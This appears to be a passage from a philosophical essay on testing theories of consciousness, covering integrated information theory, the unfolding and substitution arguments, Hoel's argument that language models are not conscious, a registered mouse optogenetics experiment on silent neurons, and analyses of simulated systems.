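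*From cacophony to hierarchy* contrasts this with computational functionalism. Computational functionalism holds that preserving the algorithm preserves consciousness, while IIT holds that preserving the system's intrinsic cause-effect structure does. The paper also points out that recurrent processing theory can be read either way, depending on whether the feedback the theory requires is a feature of the algorithm or of the physical connections.

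Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, because the number of states and of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of units. Albantakis says IIT's worked examples typically have three to six units, each either on or off. Tests on people use stand-ins for Φ, which are high in people who are awake and low in people in a coma or in dreamless sleep.

### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, contend that results of this kind can't support IIT. They call IIT and recurrent processing theory *causal structure theories*, because both make consciousness depend on how a system's elements interact. Their argument has four premises:

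1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in the case of consciousness these rest on what people report.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment can distinguish them without measuring what goes on inside them.
4. We can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what we are trying to discover.

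"The Unfolding Argument" concludes that causal structure theories are either false or outside science. They are false if an unfolded network can be conscious. If their supporters deny that it can, the theories are outside science because no experiment could support the denial.

The second premise rests on mathematical results showing that feedforward and recurrent networks can each approximate any input-output function as closely as we like, given enough units. In practice, researchers have built networks of both kinds that play Atari video games better than people do. Stimulating a brain directly, with electrodes or magnetic pulses, is not an exception to the premise, because Doerig and colleagues count the stimulation as another input.

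They imagine a surgeon replacing the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant responds to incoming spikes with the same outgoing spikes as the original tissue, so the rest of the brain works as before. The patient still says that the rain sounds like music. On a causal structure theory, the patient's experience of sound may have changed or disappeared, but every hearing test gives the same result as before the operation.

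One can also raise Φ without changing behaviour. Aaronson showed that some simple devices, such as certain grids of XOR gates, can have arbitrarily high Φ, and Tononi, who proposed IIT, agreed. Doerig and colleagues insert such a device into a feedforward network and follow it with a circuit that exactly undoes its effect. The outputs stay the same while Φ goes from 0 to a large number. By choosing the inserted network, they could arrange for a system to report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

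The stand-in for Φ rises when people wake up. Doerig and colleagues explain this by arguing that a brain has to fit inside a skull, and recurrent networks usually need far fewer neurons than feedforward ones to do the same job. For example, the parity unit needs one gate and one stored bit for a sequence of any length, while a table covering every possible sequence of 30 inputs needs over a billion entries. Evolution would therefore favour loops whether or not they make us conscious. On this account, Φ may be a good marker of consciousness in people without being consciousness itself.

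Doerig and colleagues exempt functionalist theories, such as global workspace theory, from their unfolding argument. They sketch a feedforward workspace in which each layer copies information to the next, and other networks can read it at any layer. This workspace can still broadcast information without loops, so they think global workspace theory is compatible with a feedforward network.

### Substituting any system for any other

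The exemption may not hold. Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that the problem affects nearly every theory of consciousness. An experimenter applies a theory to some of the data, such as a brain scan, to get a *prediction* about what the subject is experiencing. Other data, such as a spoken report or a button press, support an *inference* about the same experience that doesn't rely on the theory. If the prediction and the inference disagree, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

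A *substitution* replaces one system with another that gives the same reports but for which the theory being tested makes an incompatible prediction. Unfolding is one example. Others include replacing a brain with a computer program or a very large cellular automaton that produces the same behaviour. Kleiner and Hoel prove that substitutions exist for every possible report if a theory doesn't always make the same prediction and the internal data can vary independently of the reports. Since the inference from the reports stays the same and the prediction changes, the two must disagree for at least one of the systems. They conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

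The obvious way to avoid a mismatch is to tie the prediction to the report, for instance by holding that being conscious simply is having information available for report. But if the two can never differ, no experiment can count against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the reports fix the prediction, a theory is either already false or unfalsifiable, and they suggest that this may apply to some versions of global workspace theory.

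They compare consciousness with temperature to explain why other sciences don't have this problem. We can test a theory that relates temperature to the motion of molecules because a thermometer responds to temperature and we can study the molecules with a separate instrument. In research on consciousness, both the scan and the report come from the subject's physical state, and no instrument responds to the experience itself.

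Ganesh (2020) replies in *C-Wars* that the required substitutions don't exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. This is plausible for a theory that bases its predictions only on what a system does, since two systems that do the same thing would get the same prediction. But Kleiner and Hoel's other result then seems to apply to such a theory. A functionalist can avoid that result by also basing predictions on the steps between input and output, but then has to accept that a system with the same behaviour and different steps would be a substitution.

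The proof assumes that a report is evidence for the same experience whichever system produces it, and this gap matters more for IIT. Suppose a person and an unfolded network both say that they see green, but only the person does. Inferring the experience from the report is then right for the person and wrong for the network, while IIT gives the correct answer for both. The inference and IIT disagree about the network, but this implies only that reports are less reliable in some systems than in others, not that every inference from reports is wrong or that IIT is false.

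Kleiner and Hoel reject the proposal that we should trust only human reports. They say it would force us to side with a theory that implied an animal felt nothing, even if the animal behaved as if it were in pain. They also expect that experimenters could alter some internal processes in a human brain without changing the person's reports, in which case the problem would arise among humans too. The first objection works against anyone who ignores all non-human behaviour. It doesn't work against someone who gives less weight to a report when its causes differ greatly from those of our own reports, as we already do when a tape recorder plays the words "I am in pain".

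### Evidence from our own experience

Replies on behalf of IIT mostly concern what counts as evidence. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, call for a science of consciousness that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they build theories from conscious experience and think it is fair to consider a person's known internal structure when comparing the person with a black box. They would qualify the third premise by adding that a failure to find a difference between the two systems in behavioural experiments doesn't rule out a difference in consciousness.

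Albantakis similarly holds that we can validate theories of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it. A theory that succeeds there can be extended to other systems. She judges a theory partly by how much it explains and how simply. On IIT's account, the cerebellum doesn't contribute to experience, despite having more neurons than the cortex, because it consists of separate modules whose connections are mostly feedforward. IIT also offers an account of why consciousness fades in deep sleep, when cortical neurons stop affecting one another in the usual way. If the same principle explained many such facts, we would have a reason to apply it to an unfolded network, even though the network's reports couldn't confirm the result.

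Scientists often rely on reasoning of this kind, and Kleiner and Hoel themselves grant that inaccessible predictions are not unusual in science. But the reasoning is weak here because the evidence from people doesn't separate the two explanations. In a human brain, the loops and the functions they serve are present or absent together. The cerebellum may contribute nothing to consciousness because it lacks loops, or because it doesn't do the processing that consciousness requires. To decide between these, we would have to remove the loops and keep the processing, but then the reports would stay the same.

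A functionalist can't decide it by experiment either. When the patient with the implant says that the rain sounds like music, the functionalist takes this as evidence that the patient hears it, but the two sides disagree about whether such a report is good evidence after the operation. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes the difficulty for IIT as one of prediction, because the physical process that is supposed to generate consciousness needn't go with any particular behaviour. This limits what we can learn from behaviour, whichever theory is true.

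Usher (2021), in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, also rejects the argument's conclusion. A forceful objection is that the argument proves too much, because behaviour doesn't reveal which algorithm a system uses any more than it reveals whether the system has loops. For example, one parity circuit could combine its inputs one at a time, while another could count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. If premises three and four put a theory of loops outside science, they also exclude a theory on which only the first method produces an experience. But most functionalists think the method matters, which is how they distinguish their view from behaviourism.

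*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* makes this consequence precise by counting two internal states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs after every possible sequence of further inputs. The parity unit then has just two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and any system that always matches its behaviour has the same two, with or without a loop. The paper proposes also considering what would happen if we interfered with the system's internal parts. Flipping the first output then distinguishes the direct circuit from the recurrent unit, but it doesn't distinguish the chain from the recurrent unit, although IIT assigns both feedforward circuits a Φ of 0. Changing a gate would distinguish them, because changing the recurrent unit's one gate affects every step, while changing one gate in the chain doesn't affect the earlier steps.

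Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer the appeal to our own experience in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argue that science needs measurements and that we can measure experience only through reports, brain activity and the relations between them. They add that IIT separates consciousness from everything measurable, so that neither the level nor the content of consciousness has any effect. If so, we couldn't trust reports of experience, including those on which IIT's own starting points rest, and accepting IIT would give us a reason to reject it.

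A structure can help cause a report even if another structure could have produced the same report. If poison killed a man whom a knife would also have killed, the poison still killed him. Likewise, in an ordinary brain, the recurrent activity that IIT identifies with the experience is among the causes of what the person says, even if an engineer could have built something else to produce the same words.

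But the objection still has some force in the case of the implant. The patient's brain is otherwise normal, and on IIT the patient could be conscious, rational and sincerely wrong about hearing the rain. Chalmers found this sort of mistake incredible when he imagined replacing a man's neurons with chips. A supporter of IIT might reply that his chips, unlike the feedforward implant, kept the brain's fine-grained organisation, but the patient's other neurons receive the same spikes either way. A whole feedforward brain is an easier case for IIT, because if it has no experience at all, there is no subject to be mistaken.

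### What unfolding shows about testing and about experience

The argument's "false" option applies only to someone who claims both that consciousness requires loops and that an unfolded network is conscious. IIT's supporters don't claim the second, so they face only the charge that their theory is untestable. That charge is serious, but it doesn't imply that an unfolded network has experiences. A dream forgotten before waking still had some content, even though no report will ever reveal what it was about.

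Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, draw this distinction more clearly than the 2019 paper did. They apply similar reasoning to two versions of the view that only living tissue can be conscious. In the first, a machine could process information in every way a brain does and still feel nothing. They say that this could in principle be true, but that no scientific evidence could ever support it. In the second, living tissue makes possible some processing that machines can't carry out. They consider this version testable because a difference in processing could show up in what people report.

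So unfolding does not directly support the view that experience survives the change. Establishing that view requires a further premise, for example that a theory must be testable on every system to which it applies, and that whatever such a theory leaves out makes no difference to experience. The first part is a demanding standard, and the second is a claim about experience that mathematics about networks cannot establish.

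### Hoel's argument about language models

Hoel takes the step from testing to experience explicitly. In December 2025 he released a paper that he revised the following month, and in it he argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not conscious. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, limits this to what he calls baseline models, which no longer learn after their developers release them and have no extra software attached. The main steps are these:

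1. A scientific theory of consciousness must be falsifiable, and it must not be *trivial*, which it would be if its predictions could never differ from what we infer from behaviour.
2. At least one theory of this kind is true.
3. A lookup table has no internal feature that could make it conscious except its input-output function, so only a trivial theory could count it as conscious.
4. A feedforward network with a single hidden layer can match a language model's outputs as closely as we like, and a lookup table can match that network's outputs.
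5. Our reasons for thinking that a language model might be conscious come from its outputs, which stay the same through both replacements.
6. If a theory counts the language model as conscious and the table as unconscious, its prediction changes while the evidence stays the same, so the theory is falsified. If it counts both as conscious, it is trivial.

Hoel concludes that no acceptable theory counts a baseline language model as conscious, and hence that it isn't conscious.

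The only relevant difference Hoel finds between the table and the network with one hidden layer is that the network compresses the function. For example, a table-like network that computes the parity of three inputs has eight hidden units, one for each possible combination of inputs. A narrower network produces the same outputs with three hidden units, which turn on when there is at least one 1, at least two 1s, and three 1s, respectively. It adds the first and third and subtracts the second, so the inputs 1, 0 and 1 give 1 − 1 + 0, which is 0. Hoel argues that a theory can't make consciousness depend on the number of hidden units, because we could vary that number without changing any of the evidence.

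He extends the argument to theories about algorithms. Every function that a computer can compute has a shortest program, even if nobody knows how to find it. Replacing the original program with the shortest one doesn't change the outputs, so a theory has a mismatch if its verdict differs between the two. If its verdict never differs, the theory makes consciousness depend on the function alone, since the function determines how short the shortest program can be.

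The argument is weakest at its sixth step. A theory on which the language model is conscious and the table is not conflicts with what we would infer from the table's outputs. But the third step and the assumption that a non-trivial theory is true together imply that the table is not conscious. So the theory is right about the table, and the inference is wrong. It is odd to reject a theory for conflicting with an inference that Hoel himself takes to be mistaken.

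Hoel anticipates something like this. He says that if we can't trust outputs in the case of the table, we would need a reason to think that the language model is conscious that doesn't come from its outputs or from a theory. This is a good reply to anyone impressed by what a chatbot says about its feelings, because it shows that the chatbot's words are weak evidence. But it doesn't show that the model has no experiences, just as unfolding doesn't show that a feedforward brain has them. Hoel also says that someone who doubts that any non-trivial theory is true should read "non-conscious" as meaning only that no such theory is available for the system, which makes the conclusion a claim about theories.

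He gives several reasons why the argument doesn't apply equally to people. Engineers could in principle build the replacements for a language model by known methods, whereas it isn't clear that anyone can define a complete input-output function for a human being. A person also differs from a lookup table in many more ways than a language model does, so a theory of consciousness has more differences it could appeal to. He points out that trusting only human reports would be of little use to someone who believes that language models are conscious, since the models' behaviour would then be worthless as evidence. IIT's supporters wouldn't mind, because language models usually have a feedforward design with no integrated information.

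Hoel thinks that *continual learning* can save a theory from both problems. He calls a system static if the same input always produces the same output, apart from differences due to chance or to changes that its inputs didn't cause. A static system can't stand in for one that learns from every experience. A language model stays the same during a conversation, though it may appear to learn because the whole conversation goes back into it as part of each new input. Hoel infers that a theory should require a system to be learning whenever it has experience. He presents learning as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and he leaves open whether a language model might be conscious during training.

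The parity unit raises a doubt about this. It counts as non-static because it received a 1 at both the first and third steps but gave different outputs. A chain of gates can replace it for three steps without a loop or any change in connections, because each gate passes its output to the next. The same should be possible for a learner over a limited period. If the learner's response at each step depends only on its starting state and its inputs so far, a large enough feedforward network could give the same responses, including those that improve with practice. A theory on which experience requires connections to change would treat the two differently, even though they would give the same results on every test of learning during that period.

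Hoel answers that a replacement for a learner must either learn too, receive the learner's history as an additional input, or depend on someone who keeps monitoring the original. A chain that carries the history in its own wires would presumably count as learning. But if learning requires only that, it is hard to see how a theory of learning differs from a theory of behaviour over time, which Hoel would call trivial. He cites a proof that a recurrent network whose connections keep changing has no static feedforward equivalent, and notes that much of the proof depends on limited resources. He also concedes that he hasn't ruled out every replacement for a system that learns.

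### Why unfolding is not a case of idle machinery

Unfolding does not add to the evidence for the insensitivity claim, because it replaces the parts of the system that were working, whereas deleting the bell instruction leaves them as they were. The two changes are alike only in that neither can be detected from outside. The direct parity circuit has no stored bit and no gate that acts three times, so even on the sequence 1, 0, 1 it does different things to get the same answers.

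If experience survived every kind of unfolding, this would support the response thesis, which says that experience requires only the right output for every possible input. That thesis does not guarantee that a machine keeps its experience when it loses its unused parts. The jammed Olympia and the shortcut circuit, for example, do not give the right output for every input. Someone who used unfolding to argue that only the full range of behaviour matters would therefore have a reason to think that these machines might have lost their experience.

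If experience doesn't survive unfolding, that doesn't weaken the insensitivity claim. A defender of the link thesis would expect the direct circuit to differ from the recurrent unit, because different causes operate during the run. The chain is a less clear case. Each of its values sets the next, as in the original, but the values occur in different places instead of in one place at different times. Whether that matters depends on whether the relevant links are between events or between lasting parts of a system. The earlier cases didn't require an answer, because in all of them the parts that stayed active also stayed where they were.

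IIT does conflict with the insensitivity claim, but for a reason unrelated to unfolding. A system's cause-effect structure includes how its parts would respond in states they aren't in. Disconnecting an inactive part can therefore change the structure, and with it the experience, while all the activity stays the same. This means that neurons that are silent but able to fire may contribute to what someone experiences.

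## Silencing neurons that were already silent: a test in real brains

Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, derive a prediction about the brain from this consequence of IIT. They hold that neurons in the conscious part of the brain contribute to an experience even when they aren't firing, as long as they could fire. If a drug or a laser prevents those neurons from firing, they "would cease to contribute to consciousness: even though their actual state is the same".

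This contradicts the insensitivity claim, and unlike Olympia, it concerns something experimenters can try to do. Tononi and Koch compare a silent neuron to the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. A guard dog's silence is evidence that no stranger came, but not if someone has muzzled the dog. Similarly, when someone watches a film scene with no book in it, the silence of the neurons that respond to books makes certain past and future brain states less likely. If those neurons couldn't fire, they would be silent whether or not there was a book.

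Bartlett (2022), in *Does integrated information theory make testable predictions*, distinguishes *active* neurons, which are signalling to other neurons, from *inactive* ones, which could signal but aren't, and *inactivated* ones, which can't. An inactive neuron still maintains a voltage across its membrane, and that voltage may change slightly without triggering a spike. If those changes contributed to experience, the prediction would be much less surprising, because stopping them would change what the neuron was doing. Bartlett thinks IIT's supporters mean the more surprising claim that the absence of spikes is enough to contribute to experience, provided the neuron could have fired.

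He quotes Tononi's 2004 account of what the change would be like. Someone is looking at a blue screen, and their neurons for red are inactive. Removing those neurons would make the blue less distinct, perhaps like the colours some colour-blind people see. Removing the inactive neurons for shapes, sounds and thoughts as well would eventually leave no experience of blue at all. In a later version, disabling the connections between the neurons is enough.

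### Holding a silent gate at 0

A network of three gates shows what inactivation changes according to IIT. At each step:

- A becomes B OR C
- B becomes A AND C
- C becomes A XOR B

Suppose A and B are 1 and C is 0. At the next step, A is 1 and B and C are 0. Holding C at 0 during this step gives the same result, because B is enough to keep A on. The two networks differ only one step later, when C would have switched on.

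IIT describes each part by its *cause–effect repertoire*, which consists of the probabilities that the part's present state gives to the system's past and future states. To calculate these, we treat every state we haven't specified as equally likely to be on or off:

| Quantity | C is off but free to change | C is held off |
|---|---|---|
| State now, and at the next step (A, B, C) | 1, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 0 | the same |
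| Chance that A is on next, before and after learning that C is off | 3/4, then 1/2 | 1/2, then 1/2 |
| Chance that B is on next, before and after learning that C is off | 1/4, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| What A being on implies about the previous step | B or C was on, or both | B was on |
| Φ | above 0 | 0 |

In the intact network, C's silence makes it less likely that A or B will be on next. Once C is held at 0, its being off provides no information, so C no longer specifies anything about the system's future and drops out of its cause-effect structure. The other gates' repertoires change too, though not always by losing information. For example, A being on now shows that B was on. Φ falls to 0 because holding C at 0 always turns B off, whatever A does, so B still influences A but A no longer influences B, and there is no loop.

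A defender of the link thesis could accept part of this. Switching C on would have switched B on at the next step, so by the one-flip test C's silence was helping to keep B off. But IIT also counts C's connection to A, which fails that test because B was keeping A on anyway.

Tononi and Koch write that inactive elements specify a repertoire "just as much" as active ones, but this doesn't mean that both always specify the same amount of information. In *Inactive versus inactivated elements*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) apply an earlier measure to a system of four elements, which has 16 possible states. With one particular element firing, the system's state carries 4 bits of information about its previous state, enough to single out one of the 16. With none firing, it carries 1.2 bits, equivalent to narrowing the 16 down to about seven. When they inactivate one of the silent elements and replace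 its outgoing signals with noise, the structure collapses.

### Maudlin's severed synapse

Maudlin uses a similar case as an objection to computationalism. Suppose that between his two exactly matching recordings of a person's brain, someone cut a synapse connecting neurons that stayed silent during both. The cut still changed what the brain would have done in other circumstances, so Maudlin says a computationalist must allow that the person may have been conscious during the first recording and not at all during the second. He sees no reason to accept this possibility, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about the brain and experience.

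IIT's supporters accept a milder version. If the synapse belonged to the conscious part of the brain, cutting it would change the cause-effect structure and therefore the experience, but losing one connection among so many needn't end the experience. When Maudlin asks how a system could "know" that an unused part had gone, they answer that the experience is the structure, so the cut can change it without sending a signal to anything.

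Maudlin's evidence comes only from cases in which activity changed, and anaesthesia may offer some evidence on the other side. Klein points out that scientists still don't fully understand how inhaled anaesthetics such as xenon work. Anaesthetics may work partly by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have acted. If so, people may lose consciousness partly because of what their neurons can no longer do. This wouldn't make Klein a supporter of IIT, and Bartlett lists him among those who doubt its claims about silent neurons.

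Tononi and Koch describe a test that fits this possibility. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the electrical response from the scalp. In a conscious person, the pulse sets off widespread and varied activity. Under general anaesthesia or in deep sleep, the response stays local or spreads in a stereotyped way. The test therefore shows how the cortex would respond to a disturbance, which is part of its counterfactual structure.

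But this evidence is indirect, because anaesthetics also change how neurons fire when there is no pulse. Maudlin could attribute the whole loss of consciousness to that change. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to remove the neurons' ability to respond while leaving their firing as it was.

### A test in mice

*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to do this. The experiment is part of INTREPID, an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on what each theory predicts. The University of Amsterdam's INTREPID page lists Giulio Tononi as the lead for IIT, Cyriel Pennartz for neurorepresentationalism and Karl Friston for active inference.

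The last two theories treat perception as the brain's attempt to predict the causes of its sensory signals. Neurorepresentationalism holds that background firing is also necessary for experience, but only if it is strong enough to affect other neurons. Active inference focuses more on how the brain chooses actions, including shifts of attention, to reduce its uncertainty.

The experiment concerns the experience of space. IIT's supporters think the visual cortex gives rise to this experience through its grid-like connections, including those between neurons that aren't firing. If so, inactivating the silent parts of the grid should make the corresponding part of visual space disappear.

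A mouse with its head held still sees two small striped patches for 200 milliseconds, one on each side. To get a reward, it has to lick a spout on the left or right, depending on which side of centre the midpoint between the patches lies. If one patch is 34 degrees to the left of centre and the other is 106 degrees to the right, the midpoint is 36 degrees to the right, so the mouse should lick right. The mouse has to compare the two positions, not just detect a patch.

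The researchers use *optogenetics*, a method in which neurons produce a light-sensitive protein so that light can control them. Here, red light stops the neurons from firing. The researchers first map which parts of the left primary visual cortex respond to the patches. During some trials, a projector then illuminates the rest of that area while the patches are on the screen. It leaves an unlit border of about 250 micrometres around the responding parts, to avoid affecting the branches through which their neurons receive signals.

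The left side of the brain handles the right side of the visual field. If the right side disappeared from the mouse's experience, the mouse should behave somewhat like a patient with *hemineglect*, who ignores one side of space. In the arrangement that best separates the theories, the correct response is to lick right, but IIT predicts that the mouse will lick left more often, towards the only patch it still sees. In Takahashi and colleagues' illustration, right licks fall from 70% to 35% and left licks rise from 20% to 50%.

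The researchers vary the screen's background to produce three levels of activity in the neurons they inactivate. The theories make these predictions about left licks, with the confidence that their supporters attach to them:

| Background firing | IIT | Neurorepresentationalism | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically indistinguishable from zero | increase (high) | no change (high) | no change (medium) |
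| Present, but too weak to affect other areas measurably | increase (high) | no change (medium) | no change (medium) |
| Strong enough to affect other areas | increase (high) | increase (medium) | increase or decrease (low) |

Laboratories in Amsterdam and at Columbia University plan to run the experiment in parallel. They will use at least four mice, and preferably six or more, and collect up to 21 sessions at each level of activity. They can stop earlier if the data become at least three times as likely on one hypothesis as on the other (that inactivation has an effect, or that it doesn't). In some control trials, the mouse sees only one patch, which helps show whether the light interferes with detecting a patch at all. In others, the researchers shine the light on an area without the light-sensitive protein.

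When the protocol appeared in February 2025, data collection was at an early stage. A search in October 2026 found no results from the experiment.

### What a change in licking would show

If the mice lick left more often when the inactivated neurons have no detectable firing, the result would match IIT's prediction and contradict the other two. But it would also be evidence that the light had changed activity somewhere, because a mouse can lick differently only if different signals reach its muscles. If the inactivated neurons weren't going to fire, and the light did nothing else, the rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before and the mouse would lick the same way.

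Bartlett makes this argument about people. He imagines someone watching a blue screen who has to press a button if the colour changes. In half the trials, experimenters disable a silent region that contributes to seeing red. Pressing the button requires activity in the motor cortex, and disabling a region that wasn't affecting anything can't trigger that activity. Asking the person afterwards doesn't help, because forming a memory of the change also requires a change in activity. So if the person did report a change, the region probably wasn't silent. In 2012, he suggested that a very similar test could show whether experience depends only on actual activity, but he has since changed his mind.

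He also notes that Tononi seems to concede the point. In one of Tononi's examples, someone looks at a plate of spinach drained of colour and says it is grey. If a lesion then inactivated the silent neurons for colour, Tononi expects the person would still call the spinach grey, although the word could no longer mean the same to them. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the confident prediction, based on IIT, that the mice will lick differently.

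In practice, the neurons may not be completely silent. A neuron that fires once every ten seconds on average has about a 2% chance of firing in any period of 200 milliseconds. Among 100,000 such neurons, about 2,000 would fire in that time, even though a recording of a few dozen might show nothing. In the pilot experiments, firing in the primary visual cortex wasn't significantly above zero with a grey background, yet inactivating the area still reduced its activity. The reduction didn't significantly affect the one other area the researchers recorded, but it could have affected others.

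Inactivation could also deprive the responding neurons of weak excitation from their neighbours. To check, the Columbia laboratory plans to image individual neurons, including silent ones, which electrodes can't detect. It will inactivate up to 80 neurons that don't respond to the patches and see whether the activity of those that do changes. If it changes, a change in licking will have an ordinary explanation. If it doesn't, the researchers will still have to check for changes between the visual cortex and the tongue.

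If the mice lick as before, IIT's registered prediction will have failed, but its supporters could explain the failure in several ways. The light may not have inactivated enough neurons. Other visual areas, which the researchers can't target precisely enough, may have preserved a coarser experience of space. The prediction also depends on how a mouse would behave if half its visual space disappeared. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that it might divide the remaining half into a new left and right, then lick according to where the remaining patch fell within that half. They warn that a null result shouldn't count for or against a theory without other positive evidence.

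A null result would be more informative if the same mice licked differently when the background firing was strong enough to affect other areas. That difference would show that the method can change the mice's judgements, and the two results together would fit neurorepresentationalism better than IIT. But they would support the insensitivity claim only weakly, because if the neurons in the first condition were silent, inactivating them should leave the licking unchanged whether or not it changed what the mice experienced. IIT's supporters could then say, as Tononi does about the spinach, that the experience changed and the behaviour didn't. They would have to give up the claim that licking can test the prediction, and rely on IIT's explanations of other facts, such as why the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience.

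## A system simulated on an ordinary computer: which internal structure must be kept

It is hard to inactivate silent neurons without disturbing the active ones, but the designer of a simulated system knows every part and can calculate what IIT implies. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared a small network with a computer that simulates it perfectly. They concluded that, according to IIT, the two would not have the same experience, and that a computer might be able to simulate the neurons in someone's brain without having that person's experience.

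### Four units and a computer of 117

*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer that simulates a network of four units, P, Q, R and S, each either on or off. The units' present state determines their next one, so a table of 16 rows describes everything the network can do. The computer needs 117 units to simulate it. Data registers hold the simulated values of P, Q, R and S, and other units store the network's table as a program. A multiplexer, which is a circuit that selects among stored values, uses the current state to find the next one. Buffers then hold the result until a clock lets the registers store it. Each simulated step takes eight updates of the computer, and the simulated state doesn't change in between.

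According to IIT, the four units of the original network form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has no integrated information and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Marshall and colleagues then changed the target to four units that follow Rule 110, in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The target's cause-effect structure changed substantially, but the computer's stayed much the same. They say that a bigger computer of this design could simulate any target and would still break up in this way.

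The simulation keeps more of the original system's structure than Olympia's armature or a replayed brain. It would go to the right next state from any of the 16 states, and each simulated state causes the next. Unlike an unfolded network, it also keeps a loop, because the computer writes each result back into the registers. But the original units act on one another directly, while the simulated ones do so only through shared machinery. Marshall and colleagues call such shared pathways bottlenecks, and say they prevent a complex with a high Φ from forming.

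This calculation assumes IIT, so it doesn't support the theory, but it shows how much IIT requires a copy to preserve. It applies only to computers of this kind. The team plans to analyse neuromorphic hardware, whose parts work in parallel as neurons do, and leaves open whether such hardware could be conscious.

### Why outputs can't distinguish a table from a loop

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, June 2026) argues that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. This answers the common objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. The paper says critics must identify which structure the simulation lacks, as Findlay and colleagues do.

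Kanai and Ma first defined a system's structure by its outputs alone, using the rule that gave the parity unit just two states. States x and x′ count as the same when b(x, w) = b(x′, w) for every possible w, where b(x, w) is the output of a system that starts in state x and receives the inputs w. Grouping the states this way gives the system's *canonical structure*, which doesn't depend on the states' names.

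Their example has two registers, x and y, each holding 0 or 1, and an input u. At each step:

- x becomes the old y
- y becomes the old x XOR u

The current output is x and the next one reveals y, so the system has four canonical states, one for each combination of x and y.

Now suppose that a lookup table stores the right output for every sequence of inputs the system could receive. If both registers start at 0, there are seven possible sequences of up to two inputs, counting the empty one:

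| Inputs so far | What x and y would hold | Output now, then at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| none, or 0, or 0 then 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, or 0 then 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 then 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 then 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The lookup table has seven separate entries for these sequences. But entries in the same row lead to the same outputs whatever comes next, so they count as one state. The lookup table therefore has the same four canonical states as the registers, with the same transitions between them, even though none of its entries sets the value of another.

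This is a mathematical version of the response thesis, and Kanai and Ma now think that it leaves out too much.

### Reaching inside the system

Their *mechanism-enriched* structure also covers what would happen if someone interfered with the internal parts. Two states count as the same only if they give the same readings over time for every allowed intervention, every sequence of inputs and every allowed choice of parts to read. The readings can come from internal parts as well as the output.

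Suppose the registers start at 0 and receive the inputs 1, 0 and 1. The pair (x, y) goes from (0,0) to (0,1), then to (1,0) and back to (0,0), so the output is 0, 0, 1, 0. If an engineer holds y at 0 throughout, the output is always 0. The enriched structure includes the effect of this intervention and the effects of setting x or u.

A computer with two physical registers that follow these rules has the same structure. The lookup table doesn't, because it has no y to hold. An unfolded circuit has a separate part for y at each step, so the engineer would have to hold four parts to match the effect of holding one register. Kanai and Ma conclude that the circuit lacks the enriched structure, but they don't claim that a lasting register is necessary for consciousness. A recording that displays 0, 0, 1, 0 fails even without an intervention, since it would display the same sequence if the inputs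 were different.

The structure must also belong to the system itself. An observer could group a rock's states so that they matched the registers, but forcing the rock into one of those groups wouldn't have the effects that setting a register has. Kanai and Ma call a match *intrinsic realization* only if the states affect how the system behaves and responds to interference. They distinguish this from duplication, which would also reproduce the relevant physical material.

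Their main result is that if a conscious property depends only on this intrinsic structure, any system with the same structure has that property, whether it is a brain or a simulation. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. Someone who thinks consciousness requires metabolism, for example, can reject the premise or argue that metabolism is part of the structure.

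No simulation matches a brain exactly, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version. If two structures differ by less than ε, the experiences differ by less than L × ε, where L is a limit on how fast experience can change as structure changes. They don't give a value for L or settle on a way to measure the differences.

Even with those numbers, the result would show only that the toothache changes very little if the structure changes very little. It wouldn't establish that the toothache survives the loss of the bell instruction. For the toothache to stay exactly the same, that unused instruction must make no difference to the structure that matters.

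### Alternatives that working parts carry

In their answer to Olympia, Kanai and Ma propose that an alternative counts only if the component that carries it also helps produce the current state. This condition would exclude some unused parts. The y register in their example meets the condition because the machine reads it and writes to it at every step of the actual run, and it would have affected later steps differently if it had held another value.

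This condition is meant to exclude both replays and Olympia. In a replay, the parts go through the right values, but changing one value wouldn't change the next. Olympia would respond correctly to different values, but only because of the stopped copies of Klara, while the armature carries out the actual run. Neither machine has the structure of the original computation, so neither gets an experience from that structure.

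The metal blocks between Olympia's gears therefore can't end a toothache, because even the complete Olympia lacked the structure needed for one. Rust on the chains can't end it either. No float pulls on the chains during the run, so the alternatives they carry don't count, whether the chains are strong or weak.

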